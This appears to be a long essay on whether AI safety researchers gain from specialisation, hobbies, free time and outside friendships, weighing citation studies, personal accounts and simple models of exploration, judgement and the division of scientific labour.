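*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (Alnor, 2026) gives a reason to think that not every outside interest dilutes a person's expertise, even if depth matters. It separates specialisation, the *share* of someone's work that is on a topic, from experience, the *amount* of work they have done on it. A postdoc whose five papers are all on heart transplants is completely specialised. A professor with 25 papers on heart transplants and 25 on other things is only half as specialised but has far more experience of the topic.

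Alnor examined 992,519 biomedical papers by teams of two to eleven authors, and recorded whether each was among the 5% most cited in its field ten years later. Teams with a lot of experience of a paper's topic (one standard deviation above the mean) were 133% more likely to reach the top 5% than teams with little (one below). By the same comparison, more specialised teams were 55% more likely to reach it than less specialised ones. Better teams might have more experience, so he also compared papers that exactly the same team had published in the same year. The odds of reaching the top 5% were 109% higher for papers on topics where the team had a lot of experience, and 50% higher for papers on topics where it was very specialised.

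On this evidence, a safety researcher who learns Egyptology does not become worse at safety research. They lose only the experience they would have gained in those hours. Alnor assumes that each further unit of experience matters less than the one before, so that loss shrinks as a career goes on. In his comparison within teams and years, doubling a team's experience is associated with about 24% higher odds of a top paper. If the same curve held for one person's working hours, 100 more hours would raise the odds by about 6% for a newcomer with 500 hours of experience and by about 0.3% for a veteran with 10,000.

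That calculation extrapolates far from a correlation between teams and their citations, but the general pattern is plausible. A newcomer to AI safety gives up much more by spending the evening on Egypt than someone who has worked on the subject for ten years. The pattern also fits a study by Zeng and colleagues that Alnor summarises. In that study, scientists who often switched topics received fewer citations overall, but the most productive scientists rarely switched early in their careers and often switched later.

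### Focus at one time and variety over a career

Other studies that Alnor reviews suggest how the studies of depth could be right even though famous scientists have varied careers. Chakraborty and colleagues looked at computer scientists, the group in this literature closest to AI researchers. The most cited had worked on diverse topics over their careers but had kept to one or two fields at a time. De Rassenfosse and colleagues divided the careers of biomedical researchers into three-year periods. Researchers had more citations when they concentrated their work within a period, and also when they changed topics between periods.

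Liu and colleagues also found this pattern when they studied "hot streaks", runs of unusually successful work, among 20,040 scientists, 4,377 film directors and 2,016 artists. The streaks consistently came after several years of work in other disciplines, genres or styles. Güllich and colleagues include this study in their review.

Someone following this pattern would spend three years on interpretability and then three on AI policy. There is less support for splitting each week between the two. The variety comes from changing what one does at work, so the pattern doesn't particularly support studying Egyptology in the evenings. It also requires a long career, which people in AI safety may not have.

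How fast a field changes may also matter. Teodoridis and colleagues, whose results Alnor also describes, studied mathematicians before and after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly made much of Soviet mathematics accessible elsewhere. Before the collapse, generalists were more productive and had more impact than people who published in only one branch of mathematics, but afterwards the specialists did better. Teodoridis and colleagues argue that deep expertise helps people use new knowledge when it arrives quickly, while generalists have the advantage in a slow-moving field.

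AI is moving quickly, which suggests that specialists are better suited to experiments on current models. A researcher who has spent two years on tests for deception can read a new result about how models conceal their reasoning and know by the afternoon which of those tests no longer work. A colleague who spent part of those two years studying Egypt may need a week. The comparison with mathematics is imperfect, though, because Soviet theorems added to what specialists already knew, whereas a new AI model can make a specialist's knowledge of older models worthless.

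AI safety also includes work that moves much more slowly. Todd gives the example of how to treat digital minds, a question that involves law, philosophy and the study of consciousness. Only tens of people work on it, and hardly anyone has much experience with it, so a newcomer wouldn't be far behind. Breadth should matter more there, but the useful breadth would be in law and philosophy, and a person who studies them for this purpose is doing direct work.

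### What the studies leave out

Most of the studies that favour depth measure success by citations, while much of the evidence for breadth comes from prizes, sporting results and the success of operas. None of these measures whether someone's work reduces AI risk. A chatbot benchmark can get thousands of citations without making any future system safer, and a private memo that persuades a company to delay a dangerous model gets none. Work that fits an established community also gets more citations, which might put unusual ideas at a disadvantage. But such a community usually has to accept a safety idea before anyone adopts it, so a low citation count isn't a good sign either.

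Averages may also hide the rare successes that matter most. Nee and colleagues note earlier findings that unusual combinations raise both the chance of high impact and the risk of failure. If one great success in AI safety is worth hundreds of ordinary papers, people should accept more failures than someone who wants a steady stream of citations, provided that failed projects waste only time and do no harm.

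These studies also don't measure hobbies. A safety researcher who reads about Egypt every night but publishes nothing on it would count as a narrow specialist in Nee and colleagues' data, so any improvement the reading made to their papers would not appear as an effect of breadth. The pivot penalty likewise applies to publishing in an unfamiliar area, which a hobbyist doesn't do. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against changing fields often than against reading widely at home. Root-Bernstein and colleagues did count hobbies, but their evidence is the most affected by selection.

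### When AI can supply the knowledge

AI models have made it much easier to borrow a fact from another field. A researcher who is stuck can describe the problem to a model, ask who has faced a similar one, and within minutes get suggestions from Egyptology, epidemiology and a dozen other subjects. Someone who spends 200 hours studying Egypt can draw on only one of these subjects. If broad study was valuable because it supplied such facts, models have removed most of that value.

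A person still has to judge whether the model's suggestion is any good. To judge an analogy between a scribal archive and an AI company's records, they need to know how both work. The model can explain the archive, and they can check the explanation against another source. Deciding whether the comparison holds for the company takes experience of AI safety, so access to AI may make depth more valuable relative to breadth. Someone also has to think to ask whether a problem has come up before. Wide reading may help them notice when it probably has, but they can make a habit of asking without having read widely.

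Publication data don't yet show a move towards either broader or narrower research. Nee and colleagues compared 83 subfields and found that changes in the breadth of papers after 2022 were unrelated to how closely a subfield was tied to AI. Individual researchers had somewhat broader records in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014. When Nee and colleagues looked only at each person's last ten works, the increase was about half as large and could have been due to chance, so part of it may reflect people publishing more. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by 37% and the topics of individual papers became narrower, but the range of work that papers cited stayed the same or widened slightly. Scientists seem to have kept their own work focused while getting their breadth from colleagues and reading.

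A remaining argument for personal breadth is that everyone is asking the same few models. Nee and colleagues cite research in which scientists who used AI were more productive and had more impact, but collectively covered fewer topics. If hundreds of safety researchers ask similar models similar questions, they may all get the same suggestions and miss the same things. A colleague who knows an obscure subject well might notice what the others have missed. A group can get this benefit with little extra effort from people who already know such subjects, whereas a researcher who starts on Egyptology now would need hundreds of hours of study.

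## Whether free time improves the choice of what to work on

Rest and wide reading mostly help someone do better at a project they have already chosen. That help is worth little if the project is poor, and does harm if the project raises AI risk. Time away from work might do much more good if it led the person to switch to a better project.

Defenders of slack, or uncommitted time, energy and attention, hope that it helps people choose what to work on. Slack differs from rest. A researcher who sleeps nine hours a night and plans every waking hour is well rested but has no slack. The benefit is different too, since a better choice of work can be valuable even if the person gets no more done per hour.

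In *Slack gives you space to notice reflect on subtle things*, Raemon describes a winter when the team at Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, took on many difficult projects at once. When Raemon discussed the usual dangers of this with John Wentworth, Wentworth replied that the point of slack was to give people room to notice subtle things and think about them. Overloaded people deal with urgent problems first, and exhaustion eventually forces them to recover, but nothing forces them to notice what they have overlooked. Raemon therefore thinks that noticing is the first thing people lose, and that they lose it without warning.

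Free time plausibly improves the choice of what to work on, but this is hard to check because people can't count missed observations the way they can count hours of sleep. The evidence on free time is mostly personal histories and mathematical models, and is much weaker than the evidence on long hours.

### Hobbies that turned into important work

Steven Byrnes argues in *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* that people often find their most valuable projects in their spare time. David Denkenberger, a professor of mechanical engineering, became curious about food supplies during a nuclear winter, when smoke in the atmosphere would ruin harvests. He researched the subject in his free time, apparently with no formal experience of it, and now leads ALLFED, which works on feeding people after such a disaster. GiveWell began as a club in which Holden Karnofsky, Elie Hassenfeld and some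 hedge fund colleagues pooled their money and investigated which charities deserved it.

Byrnes's own career has followed the same pattern. As a graduate student in physics, he wanted to invent better solar cells and worked in four laboratories. His two papers from the first two labs now have about 1,400 and 500 citations, but by his account neither project had any chance of making practical solar cells cheaper or better. In his free time, he tidied up some code for simulating how light behaves in a solar cell and put it online. People at two or more solar companies have since told him they use it. In 2019 he took up AI safety as a hobby, reading and commenting on LessWrong in the time left over from a full-time job and caring for two young children. He followed his interests, taught himself neuroscience, and eventually won a grant to do AI safety research full time.

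Byrnes's explanation is that a job must be important and somebody must be willing to pay for it now. Anyone who insists on both has to compromise on each. Jobs bring far more time, money and colleagues, but he thinks hobbies can make up for having less of these with "better aim".

An invented example with 100 possible projects shows how much the choice of project might matter. An hour on the best project is worth 100 units, an hour on any of the next nine is worth 10, and an hour on any of the other ninety is worth 1. Employers pick ten projects to pay for, without regard to value. Someone who recognises the best project and works on it unpaid produces 100 units an hour, while someone who takes the best of the ten paid projects produces about 16 on average. Five hours a week of unpaid work on the best project are then worth 500 units, not far short of the average of about 640 from a 40-hour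 job.

This result generously assumes that the hobbyist can tell which project is most valuable and that employers choose their ten at random. A hobbyist who also picks at random averages only 2.8 units an hour. Employers who are good at spotting valuable projects will include the best one in their ten, and many employers in AI safety exist to reduce AI risk, so they should choose a good deal better than at random.

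Some evidence suggests that research funders avoid unusual work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, use a mathematical model to explain why researchers themselves avoid risk. Other scientists can see a researcher's results, but not how hard the researcher worked or how much risk they took, so when a project fails, nobody can tell whether it was risky or the researcher was lazy. Rewards that keep researchers working hard therefore also push them towards safe projects, which reliably produce results.

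Someone with a hobby doesn't have to prove to anyone that they have been busy, and their income doesn't depend on the result, so they can take the gamble. But the same freedom lets a bad project run on for years. One person who read a draft of Byrnes's essay knew several people who had put huge effort into side projects that were making no progress, and suspected that they would have given up sooner if they had tried full-time. Byrnes answers that people should drop such projects, which is good advice but leaves open how they would recognise them.

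### The hobbies nobody hears about

The larger problem with Byrnes's examples is survivorship bias, the error of judging an activity by its successes because the failures are less visible. Nobody knows how many people tried similar hobbies, so the examples can't be used to calculate the chance that such a hobby becomes important. If 20 celebrated projects began as hobbies, that chance is one in ten if 200 people tried and one in a thousand if 20,000 did.

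Byrnes also says that almost everyone who has started something really new did so in their free time, before anyone paid them for it. This is true almost by definition, since few employers pay for work that nobody has thought of yet. The claim could be true even if almost no hobbies lead to anything new.

The story about solar cells is better evidence, because Byrnes counts his failures as well as his successes and compares paid and unpaid work by the same person. But he is one person judging his own work, and his free-time projects probably drew on what he learned in the labs. AI safety was also his fifth intense hobby to last several years.

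*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) compares many more people. In biomedicine and chemistry, the most cited papers and papers by prize winners used rare and risky strategies more often than the typical paper did. The data still leave out projects that failed too badly to be published. The comparison also concerns scientists' publications, so it supports taking risks in research but doesn't show that people need free time to do so.

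Byrnes isn't sure how much free time people need. Scott Alexander did some of his best writing during a medical residency, when doctors have very little of it. Many other people have plenty of free time and spend it watching television or building model ships. Byrnes can't say what makes the difference, and his list of ingredients for a hobby that changes the world has only three question marks for it. One commenter thinks that the people who accomplish most have usually had small to moderate amounts of slack and used it well by choosing neglected questions.

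Another commenter, a software engineer at a startup, tried a plan like Byrnes's and failed. The engineer wanted to write a short article on AI safety alongside the job, and regularly talked with a researcher in the field. But the job left too little energy, the paper the engineer chose to study turned out not to be central to AI safety, and the article never appeared. The engineer expected to produce almost nothing in a year at that rate, and therefore saved money and planned to quit for several months of full-time research. This suggests that some people explore better in one long block than in the evenings, when they are tired from work. The engineer still advised others to try AI safety as a hobby first.

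These examples are also less like studying Egyptology than they seem. Denkenberger was reading about a possible global famine, the founders of GiveWell were comparing charities, and Byrnes was reading about AI safety. They all did unpaid work on important problems, and Byrnes's hobby was direct work on AI safety. A commenter makes a similar point about the "gentlemen scientists" who did research before governments funded it. Charles Darwin and the balloonist Joseph Montgolfier explored without hurrying, but they pursued the big scientific and practical questions of their time.

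GiveWell is the best example for a defender of unrelated interests. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky recalls people telling him that nobody who understood AI would spend their time on a charity evaluator. He thinks GiveWell's success ended up greatly helping AI safety, and he went on to co-found Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety. He concludes that doing anything really well prepares a person to do other things. That is a reason to do ambitious things outside AI, but GiveWell was a full-time organisation for most of those years, and an evening with the motorcycle is unlikely to lead to anything similar.

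### When exploring is worth the time

To work out how good the chances have to be, take someone whose work is worth 1 unit for each unit of time. They spend the first tenth of their remaining career exploring, and have a probability *p* of finding work that is three times as valuable. If they find it, they do it for the other nine-tenths. Otherwise they return to their old work. Their expected total is

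0.9 × (1 + 2*p*).

Without exploring, they would have produced 1, so exploring is better when *p* is more than about 5.6%. In general, someone who spends a share *s* of their time looking for work *k* times as valuable needs a chance of at least *s*/((1 − *s*)(*k* − 1)) of finding it for exploring to be worthwhile.

| Share of time spent exploring | Work twice as valuable | Work three times as valuable | Work ten times as valuable |
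|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

Safety projects probably differ in value by much more than a factor of three, so these chances look achievable. But the calculation assumes that the person explores first, loses no time switching, and then gets the full benefit for the rest of their career. Someone who explores for half a day every week, and on average finds the better work halfway through their career, benefits for only half as long and needs about an 11% chance of finding it. If learning the new job takes another tenth of the person's time, even someone who explores first needs a 6.7% chance.

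The person must also recognise better work when they see it. Every four percentage points of risk that they switch by mistake to work worth half as much as their old job cancel one point of the chance of success. A commenter on Byrnes's essay warns that without a mentor, or unusual luck or talent, people need at least a few years of study before they can set themselves useful research projects. Only the chance that free time adds should count, because people sometimes hear of better work without looking for it.

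These figures apply to any form of exploration, so we have to compare hobbies with other ways of looking for better work. Someone who spends four or five hours a week talking to people in other parts of AI safety and reading about problems that few people work on might well have a 5.6% chance of finding something three times as valuable. The same hours spent on Egyptology would very likely give them a much smaller chance.

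Exploring has also become less necessary in one respect, because a person who wants a better project can now start by spending an evening reading a list of them. In July 2025 Karnofsky gave 80,000 Hours a list of 39 projects he would be excited to see happen, many of them with clear goals, and he thought there were probably many more. But choosing well matters more when the list is longer, and a list can only include projects that someone has already thought of.

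Sometimes it may be best to wait for a better question. Matuschak's notes on slack quote Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, who would rather read a mystery novel for months than take on a lesser question and miss a better one. Studying Egyptology would work just as well, since the activity doesn't have to teach him anything. But waiting is better only if a much better question turns up that the person could not have taken up while busy. Most people can drop a lesser project when something better appears, so they lose less by working in the meantime.

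### What suits a field and what suits its members

A field can benefit when some of its members work on ideas that look worse than the leading one. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists rejected continental drift because the forces it required seemed impossibly large, but a few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on it. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) argues that geology was better off than if everyone had given up on the idea, even if it was unreasonable for du Toit himself to pursue it.

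Kitcher explains why with an imaginary molecule whose structure chemists want to discover. X-ray photographs are the more promising method and building models is the less promising one. Every chemist sensibly chooses the photographs, and they are still working on the problem. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can succeed. The chance that a method succeeds rises with the number of people using it, but by less each time, according to the formula

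*P*(*n*) = *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *n* is the number of people, *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 chemists, that *p* is 60% for photographs and 30% for models, and that *k* is 0.05, so that each extra chemist closes about 5% of the remaining gap.

| How the chemists choose | Using photographs | Building models | Chance that somebody succeeds |
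|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Each tries to win a personal prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |
| A planner divides them in the best way | 57 | 43 | 83% |

The chemists who only want the prize do almost as well as the planner could. They move to the less popular method because fewer rivals there would share the credit if it works. Kitcher concludes that ambition can help a community to explore, but he also shows that a large community of selfish scientists can get stuck on one method when a scientist who switches alone achieves nothing.

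If AI safety resembles this community of chemists, and nearly everyone in it works on the same two or three ideas, the field would benefit if some people looked elsewhere. But with everyone else working on photographs, the hundredth chemist adds about 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success by joining them and 1.5 points by building models, so a chemist who asked how much their own hour would add would already have switched to models. People crowd into one method when they ask which method is best instead of where one more person would help most. People who think in terms of the marginal hour, as steven0461 does, should be less prone to this mistake, provided that they follow their own field closely enough to know what everyone else is doing.

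Kummerfeld and Zollman (2015), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, simulate scientists who repeatedly choose between options without knowing how often each succeeds. According to their summary, encouraging unpopular, risky science would sometimes improve the results. Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, explain that the obstacle here is free riding. Everyone learns when a scientist tests an option that looks poor, but only that scientist loses the time, so each prefers to leave the testing to someone else.

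For example, suppose that one of 20 researchers spends 10% of their time exploring, with a 2% chance of finding work three times as valuable for all of them. The explorer's own expected output falls by about 6%, but each of the other 19 can expect to produce 4% more, a total gain of about three-quarters of one person's output. The group gains far more than the explorer loses, at least if the other 19 recognise the better work and it remains as valuable when they all do it. An explorer who cares only about reducing AI risk will explore for the sake of that gain, but one who needs to publish enough to keep a job may not.

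Other models make this conclusion less secure. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two of the assumptions behind Kitcher's model and a similar one and got quite different behaviour, according to Weisberg's description of their project, *Division of Cognitive Labor*. They doubt that pursuing credit reliably leads scientists to divide their work in the best way. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, argue against Weisberg and Muldoon that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best way to search. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, find that scientists who choose problems in their own interest may spread out efficiently but are not guaranteed to.

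Exploring also takes time that a field may not have. Wu and O'Connor point out that whatever helps the simulated scientists agree on the right answer generally makes them slower to agree on anything. Slower agreement would have been better for research on peptic ulcers, where a flawed but influential 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Nobody overturned this belief until the 1980s. AI safety might not have thirty years to correct such a mistake, but it might not have time to try every idea that looks second-best either.

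These models give funders a reason to pay some people to explore, as Kummerfeld and Zollman suggest. That isn't a reason for everyone in the field to take up a hobby, because explorers in the models help the group by testing another approach to the same problem, and someone who studies Egypt in the evenings isn't testing anything about AI.

### When the work might do harm

A poor project could raise AI risk as well as waste time, though the reasoning so far has covered only the wasted time. Elias Schmied argues that people working on AI safety are very unsure whether their work lowers the risk or raises it, so they need good judgement to avoid doing harm. Since trying hard distorts that judgement, Schmied concludes that they should, other things being equal, try less hard.

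The claim about uncertainty is well supported. Schmied lists ways safety work could backfire, though without believing all of them. A badly designed law could make things worse, activists could turn people against their own cause, and research meant to make AI safer could also make it more capable. Karnofsky gave 80,000 Hours further examples. A promising technique for stopping AI systems from scheming against people might fail after drawing researchers away from one that would have worked. It might also convince people the problem was solved, or help a small group seize power with AI that reliably obeys them.

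The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked Karnofsky whether the odds that a well-defined project would help were closer to 60 to 40 or 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were worse than 51 to 49 for anyone trying to improve the very long-run future. Wiblin suggested 60 to 40 for some technical and security work, judged by the next few decades, and Karnofsky agreed that this is more reasonable for narrower aims. Both were giving rough impressions, and both thought AI safety was well worth working on.

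A field can do good on average even when each project is this uncertain. If every project had a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, 1,000 independent projects would have about a 73% chance of doing more good than harm, and 10,000 would have about a 98% chance. Karnofsky likewise thinks that doubling all the work in the field would be more likely to do good than any one person's choice. Adding projects helps less if many of them share a mistaken assumption, because they will then go wrong together.

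Good judgement is extremely valuable when it is unclear whether a project will help or harm. Suppose that each of a person's projects has a 55% chance of helping, and that a harmful project does as much damage as a helpful one does good. Out of 100 projects, on average 55 help and 45 harm, so the net benefit equals that of 10 helpful projects. If better judgement raises the chance to 56%, the net benefit rises to 12. The person could then give up a sixth of their working hours and still do as much good as before.

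| Chance that the work helps | Share of hours worth giving up for one more percentage point | In a 45-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | 22.5 hours |
| 55% | 16.7% | 7.5 hours |
| 60% | 9.1% | 4.1 hours |
| 75% | 3.8% | 1.7 hours |
| 90% | 2.4% | 1.1 hours |

If the work has a 55% chance of helping, a hobby that takes one hour out of a 45-hour week breaks even if it raises that chance to just over 55.1%. That is much easier than getting 2.3% more done in each of the remaining 44 hours, which would add the same value.

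The result depends heavily on the assumption that harm and benefit are the same size. If a harmful project does only half as much damage as a helpful one does good, going from 55% to 56% is worth about 4% of the person's hours, or two hours in a 45-hour week. The result also depends on what the person does after discovering a mistake. Moving from 55 helpful projects to 56 means replacing a harmful project with a helpful one. If harm and benefit are equal, someone who stops the harmful project without replacing it gets half the gain, which is worth giving up about 9% of their hours.

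A small fall in the chance matters as much as a small rise, since an activity that lowers it from 55% to 54% removes a fifth of the value of the person's work. A hobby that brings someone new opinions might lower the chance as easily as raise it. If careful thought puts the chance below 50%, the person should stop the project rather than take an extra evening off.

### Whether trying hard distorts judgement

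Schmied's argument also depends on the claim that trying hard makes people's judgment worse, and this is its weakest part. Schmied defends the claim mainly with a footnote calling it well known in psychology. Psychologists know that people accept evidence for a conclusion they like more readily than evidence against it, but that doesn't show that a person who works 60 hours a week is more prone to this bias than one who works 35.

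"Trying hard" can mean wanting a result very badly or spending many hours on it. Wanting a result is the more obvious cause of bias, and a hobby may not reduce it. A financial stake can also cause bias, and time off doesn't change the stake. 80,000 Hours notes that Karnofsky's wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, where he now works, and that this gives him a large financial stake in its success. A researcher whose salary, reputation and friendships depend on a project has strong reasons to believe in it, however few hours they work.

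Long hours are more likely to do harm by leaving people no room to think. At his previous job, Byrnes sometimes worked on lidar, a laser sensor for self-driving cars, and sometimes on military navigation. He cared a great deal about the lidar, so he thought about it at night and in the shower, and he made slow progress on his hobby of AI safety. The navigation work never excited him much, and during those periods he thought about AI safety instead. Similarly, a safety researcher absorbed in a project may have no attention left for asking whether it is the right one. Byrnes's account is one person's recollection, but many people will recognise the experience.

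Biased judgement in individuals can help a group. Wu and O'Connor describe models in which stubborn scientists, or scientists who favour evidence that fits their beliefs, keep testing an unpopular theory long enough to discover that it is right. If AI safety works like this, the field may gain from having some people who are too attached to their ideas. But the argument is much weaker when a mistaken project does active harm. Wu and O'Connor give the example of doctors who harm their patients by continuing to explore the theory that cigarettes promote health.

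A commenter on Schmied's essay agreed with the argument but thought its conclusion was slightly wrong, since reflecting on one's course of action can also be a way of trying hard. Schmied replied that consciously trying to be more objective may not have the same effect as trying less hard, but was also unhappy with the essay's framing. The commenter seems right. A researcher who spends Friday afternoon looking for reasons to abandon their own project is trying hard, and in a way that is reasonable given the uncertainty. People need to push less hard in one fixed direction, which doesn't necessarily mean working fewer hours.

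Schmied doesn't say how much anyone should change, and allows that reasons for trying even harder might outweigh this one. The argument is also stronger for some people than for others. Someone building a tool that others will use in ways nobody can predict has more reason to worry that their work will do net harm than someone fixing a known security hole.

### Hobbies or scheduled reflection

A person who accepts that judgement is so valuable can try to improve it directly. They might spend four hours a month writing down how their project could do harm, what evidence would make them stop, and what else they could be doing. This takes about 2% of their time if they work 45 hours a week. If their work has a 55% chance of helping, the exercise breaks even if it raises that chance by about a tenth of a percentage point.

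To justify a hobby, we need a reason to think that an hour of it improves judgement more than an hour of scheduled review does. Raemon's account offers one, because people don't necessarily notice subtle doubts at a scheduled time. Someone may be washing up when they first sense that a project no longer makes sense, and a review only covers the questions they already know to ask. That supports leaving some hours empty, but a serious hobby can fill them. If people think in the shower about whatever excites them most, as Byrnes did with lidar, a researcher who is rebuilding an engine will think about the engine. A dull walk should therefore be better than such a hobby for noticing that something is wrong at work.

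Unlike the walk or the review, a serious hobby might make it easier for people to look honestly at evidence that their project does harm. Someone who is also a respected restorer of motorcycles has less to lose by admitting the harm than someone whose whole life is the project. If hobbies often have this effect, it could be worth many hours, particularly when it is very uncertain whether the work helps or harms. This is only a conjecture, though, and a hobbyist who still needs the salary may be just as reluctant to give up the project.

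For most people, the easiest first step is therefore to schedule the review and keep a few hours a week free. Those who already do this would gain less from another free hour. People who always decide at their reviews to carry on can't easily tell whether their project is sound or they are fooling themselves, so they need to hear from somebody who didn't choose it.

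## What friends and contacts outside the field contribute

A friend who works on something else is an obvious person to ask whether a project still makes sense. That friend might also pass on useful news, join the field or help someone in it, or offer comfort after a bad week. These benefits come from different people and take very different amounts of time, although people who defend a social life tend to treat them as one. A near stranger can supply a useful fact in one conversation, whereas comfort usually comes from people one has known for years.

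### News from acquaintances

Researchers have tested the claim about information most thoroughly. *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off* (Aral and Van Alstyne, 2011) quotes the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who argued in 1973 that acquaintances, or "weak ties", bring people more new information than close friends do. Close friends tend to know one another and so hear the same things, while acquaintances "move in circles different from our own". A safety researcher's colleagues have probably all read the same papers, but an acquaintance at a standards agency may know about a public consultation that none of them has noticed.

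In 2022, MIT News reported a test of this idea by Karthik Rajkumar, a computational social scientist at LinkedIn, and colleagues. Over five years, LinkedIn randomly varied its suggestions of people whom users may know, so that some of its more than 20 million users in the test formed more weak ties and others more strong ones. The users made about two billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. The researchers looked at how often a user joined a company where a connection already worked, at least a year after the two had connected.

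A new connection was most likely to lead to a job when the two people shared a moderate number of contacts, and the chance fell once they shared more than about ten. Pairs who seldom messaged each other also did better than pairs who messaged often. These findings rely on random variation in the data, whereas simple correlations in the same data had made strong ties look more useful.

These results support joining a motorcycle club less than the phrase "weak ties" suggests. People who shared almost no contacts with a user were also less useful than people who shared some. A researcher looking for a job would do better to meet a security engineer whom several colleagues know than to join a club where nobody has met anyone in AI. Adding a connection on LinkedIn also takes much less time than an evening at a club. Anyone can pass on news of a vacancy, but an idea that helps with research usually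 needs a long explanation. The experiment is decent evidence that acquaintances help people find safety jobs, but much weaker evidence that they improve the work itself.

### People who connect separate groups

*Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) is more directly about people's work. Burt surveyed 673 managers who ran a large American electronics company's supply chain and asked each for the one change they would make to improve it. Two senior managers rated the 455 answers for value on a scale from one to five, without knowing who had written them. Burt then compared the ratings with how closely each manager's discussion partners were connected to one another.

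| The manager's discussion partners | Average rating | Ideas that both judges dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly in separate groups | 2.4 | 14% |
| In between | 1.7 | 37% |
| Mostly connected to one another | 1.5 | 43% |

Senior and better educated managers also had better ideas on average, but those differences disappeared once Burt controlled for their contacts. He explains the result by describing creativity as "an import-export business", in which something ordinary in one group can be a valuable insight in another.

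The survey can't show that the contacts caused the good ideas, since inventive people may attract a wider circle. The judges also ran large divisions, so they may have favored ideas that connected different parts of the company, and managers with contacts across it were more likely to have such ideas. Burt doubts this but says that only an experiment could rule it out. Only 16 of the managers had tried to win support for their idea. Lack of adoption is also a problem in AI safety, where it causes many projects to fail.

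Burt also found that managers with contacts beyond their own business unit got better ratings than those whose contacts were all inside it, but the advantage vanished when he compared managers with equally open networks. Managers whose contacts were in separate groups tended to have better ideas, whether or not those groups were far away. An interpretability researcher might therefore get much of the benefit of outside friendships within the field, by having lunch with people who work on AI policy.

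The most useful information from contacts outside the field is probably the kind that nobody writes down. A friend in a government agency may know that the official in charge of a policy proposal ignores long memos, and that a colleague has been looking for exactly this proposal. An AI model can explain the formal procedure in a minute, but its answer is unlikely to include those details.

Outside contacts involve what Aral and Van Alstyne call a trade-off between diversity and bandwidth. People usually talk much more with those close to them, so colleagues can supply more new information in total even if they repeat themselves. Suppose a researcher talks with colleagues for 20 hours a month and 5% of what they say is both new and useful. One hour a month with an outside friend, a third of it new and useful, supplies only a third as much as the colleagues do in total. The next hour is still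 better spent with the friend, because it brings over six times as much new and useful information as another hour with colleagues. But if only a tenth of that information from the friend is relevant to AI safety, the hour is better spent with colleagues. A friend in government could easily provide enough relevant information to justify the hour, but most friends from a hobby such as motorcycling would not.

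### Whether closed groups judge worse

Some people in the field think it has suffered from keeping to itself. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews about the movement's mistakes, and common answers included insularity and too little independent thought. The interviewees disagreed a good deal, and others complained that the movement had put people off with weird or extreme views. These are members' opinions of their own group, so they show that the worry is real, but not that more outside friends would have improved the group's judgement.

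In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks that many employees of the leading AI companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch, and that living among people who find this normal distorts their view of technical progress. His evidence is his own conversations with them and the agreement of friends who work elsewhere. But those friends are also a social circle, and they might share a mistake of their own.

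Lambert also grants that many of these insiders bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right about its progress, more often than he would have been. A researcher who deferred to sceptical friends ten years ago would have dropped a view that turned out to be correct. Lambert now expects AI to speed up its own development far less than the insiders do. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, published two months later, gives the insiders' view some support.

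Speed is also a good argument for closed groups. Two researchers who share assumptions can discuss a failed experiment in five minutes, whereas an outsider would need an hour just to learn what the experiment was for. Most technical questions require background that outsiders lack; a friend who restores motorcycles, for example, can't tell whether a test for deception in AI models works.

The same friend can ask who will use the test, and notice when the answer is vague. Outsiders are most useful for asking whether anyone wants the result, or whether the plan depends on something only people in the field believe. If the people Salamon consulted before she put off having a child shared her expectations about AI, they were poorly placed to question them.

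Getting criticism from outside the field takes little time. Someone could describe their project to a sensible outsider for an hour every three months and get most of what an outsider can offer. The outsider needn't be a friend, and a retired civil servant or an engineer from another industry might give better criticism. Friendship helps mainly because a friend is more likely to say that the whole project sounds mistaken, although some friends keep quiet to be kind.

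### Recruits and allies

Friends can also enter the field themselves, and one recruit may contribute thousands of hours. Published accounts of how people enter AI safety contain little evidence about how often a friend was the deciding factor. *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on conversations with eleven researchers and warns that they are not a random sample and that survivorship bias may affect the results. *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field-Building Insights* covers more people, but much of it concerns their plans or what would help them. For example, most of the 61 people who answered questions about an introductory course intended to look for a job, internship or fellowship.

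We can still work out how likely recruitment has to be for an hour with friends to match an hour of direct work. Suppose a recruit works 2,000 hours a year for five years, and 30% of that is work nobody else would have done, as the student in Pennsylvania guessed for new researchers. The recruit then adds 3,000 hours. If those hours are as valuable as the recruiter's own, an hour with friends needs a one in 3,000 chance of producing a recruit. Someone who sees friends outside the field for two hours a week spends about 1,000 hours with them in ten years, so they need about a one in three chance of recruiting one of them in that time.

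An estimate of one in three might be realistic for a doctoral student whose friends also study computer science. *Interpersonal Approaches for X-Risk Education*, written by a student in that position, suggests that a good friend in a computing or mathematics programme may be more receptive than a professor, though less influential. The estimate is far too optimistic for someone whose friends are mechanics and nurses in their fifties.

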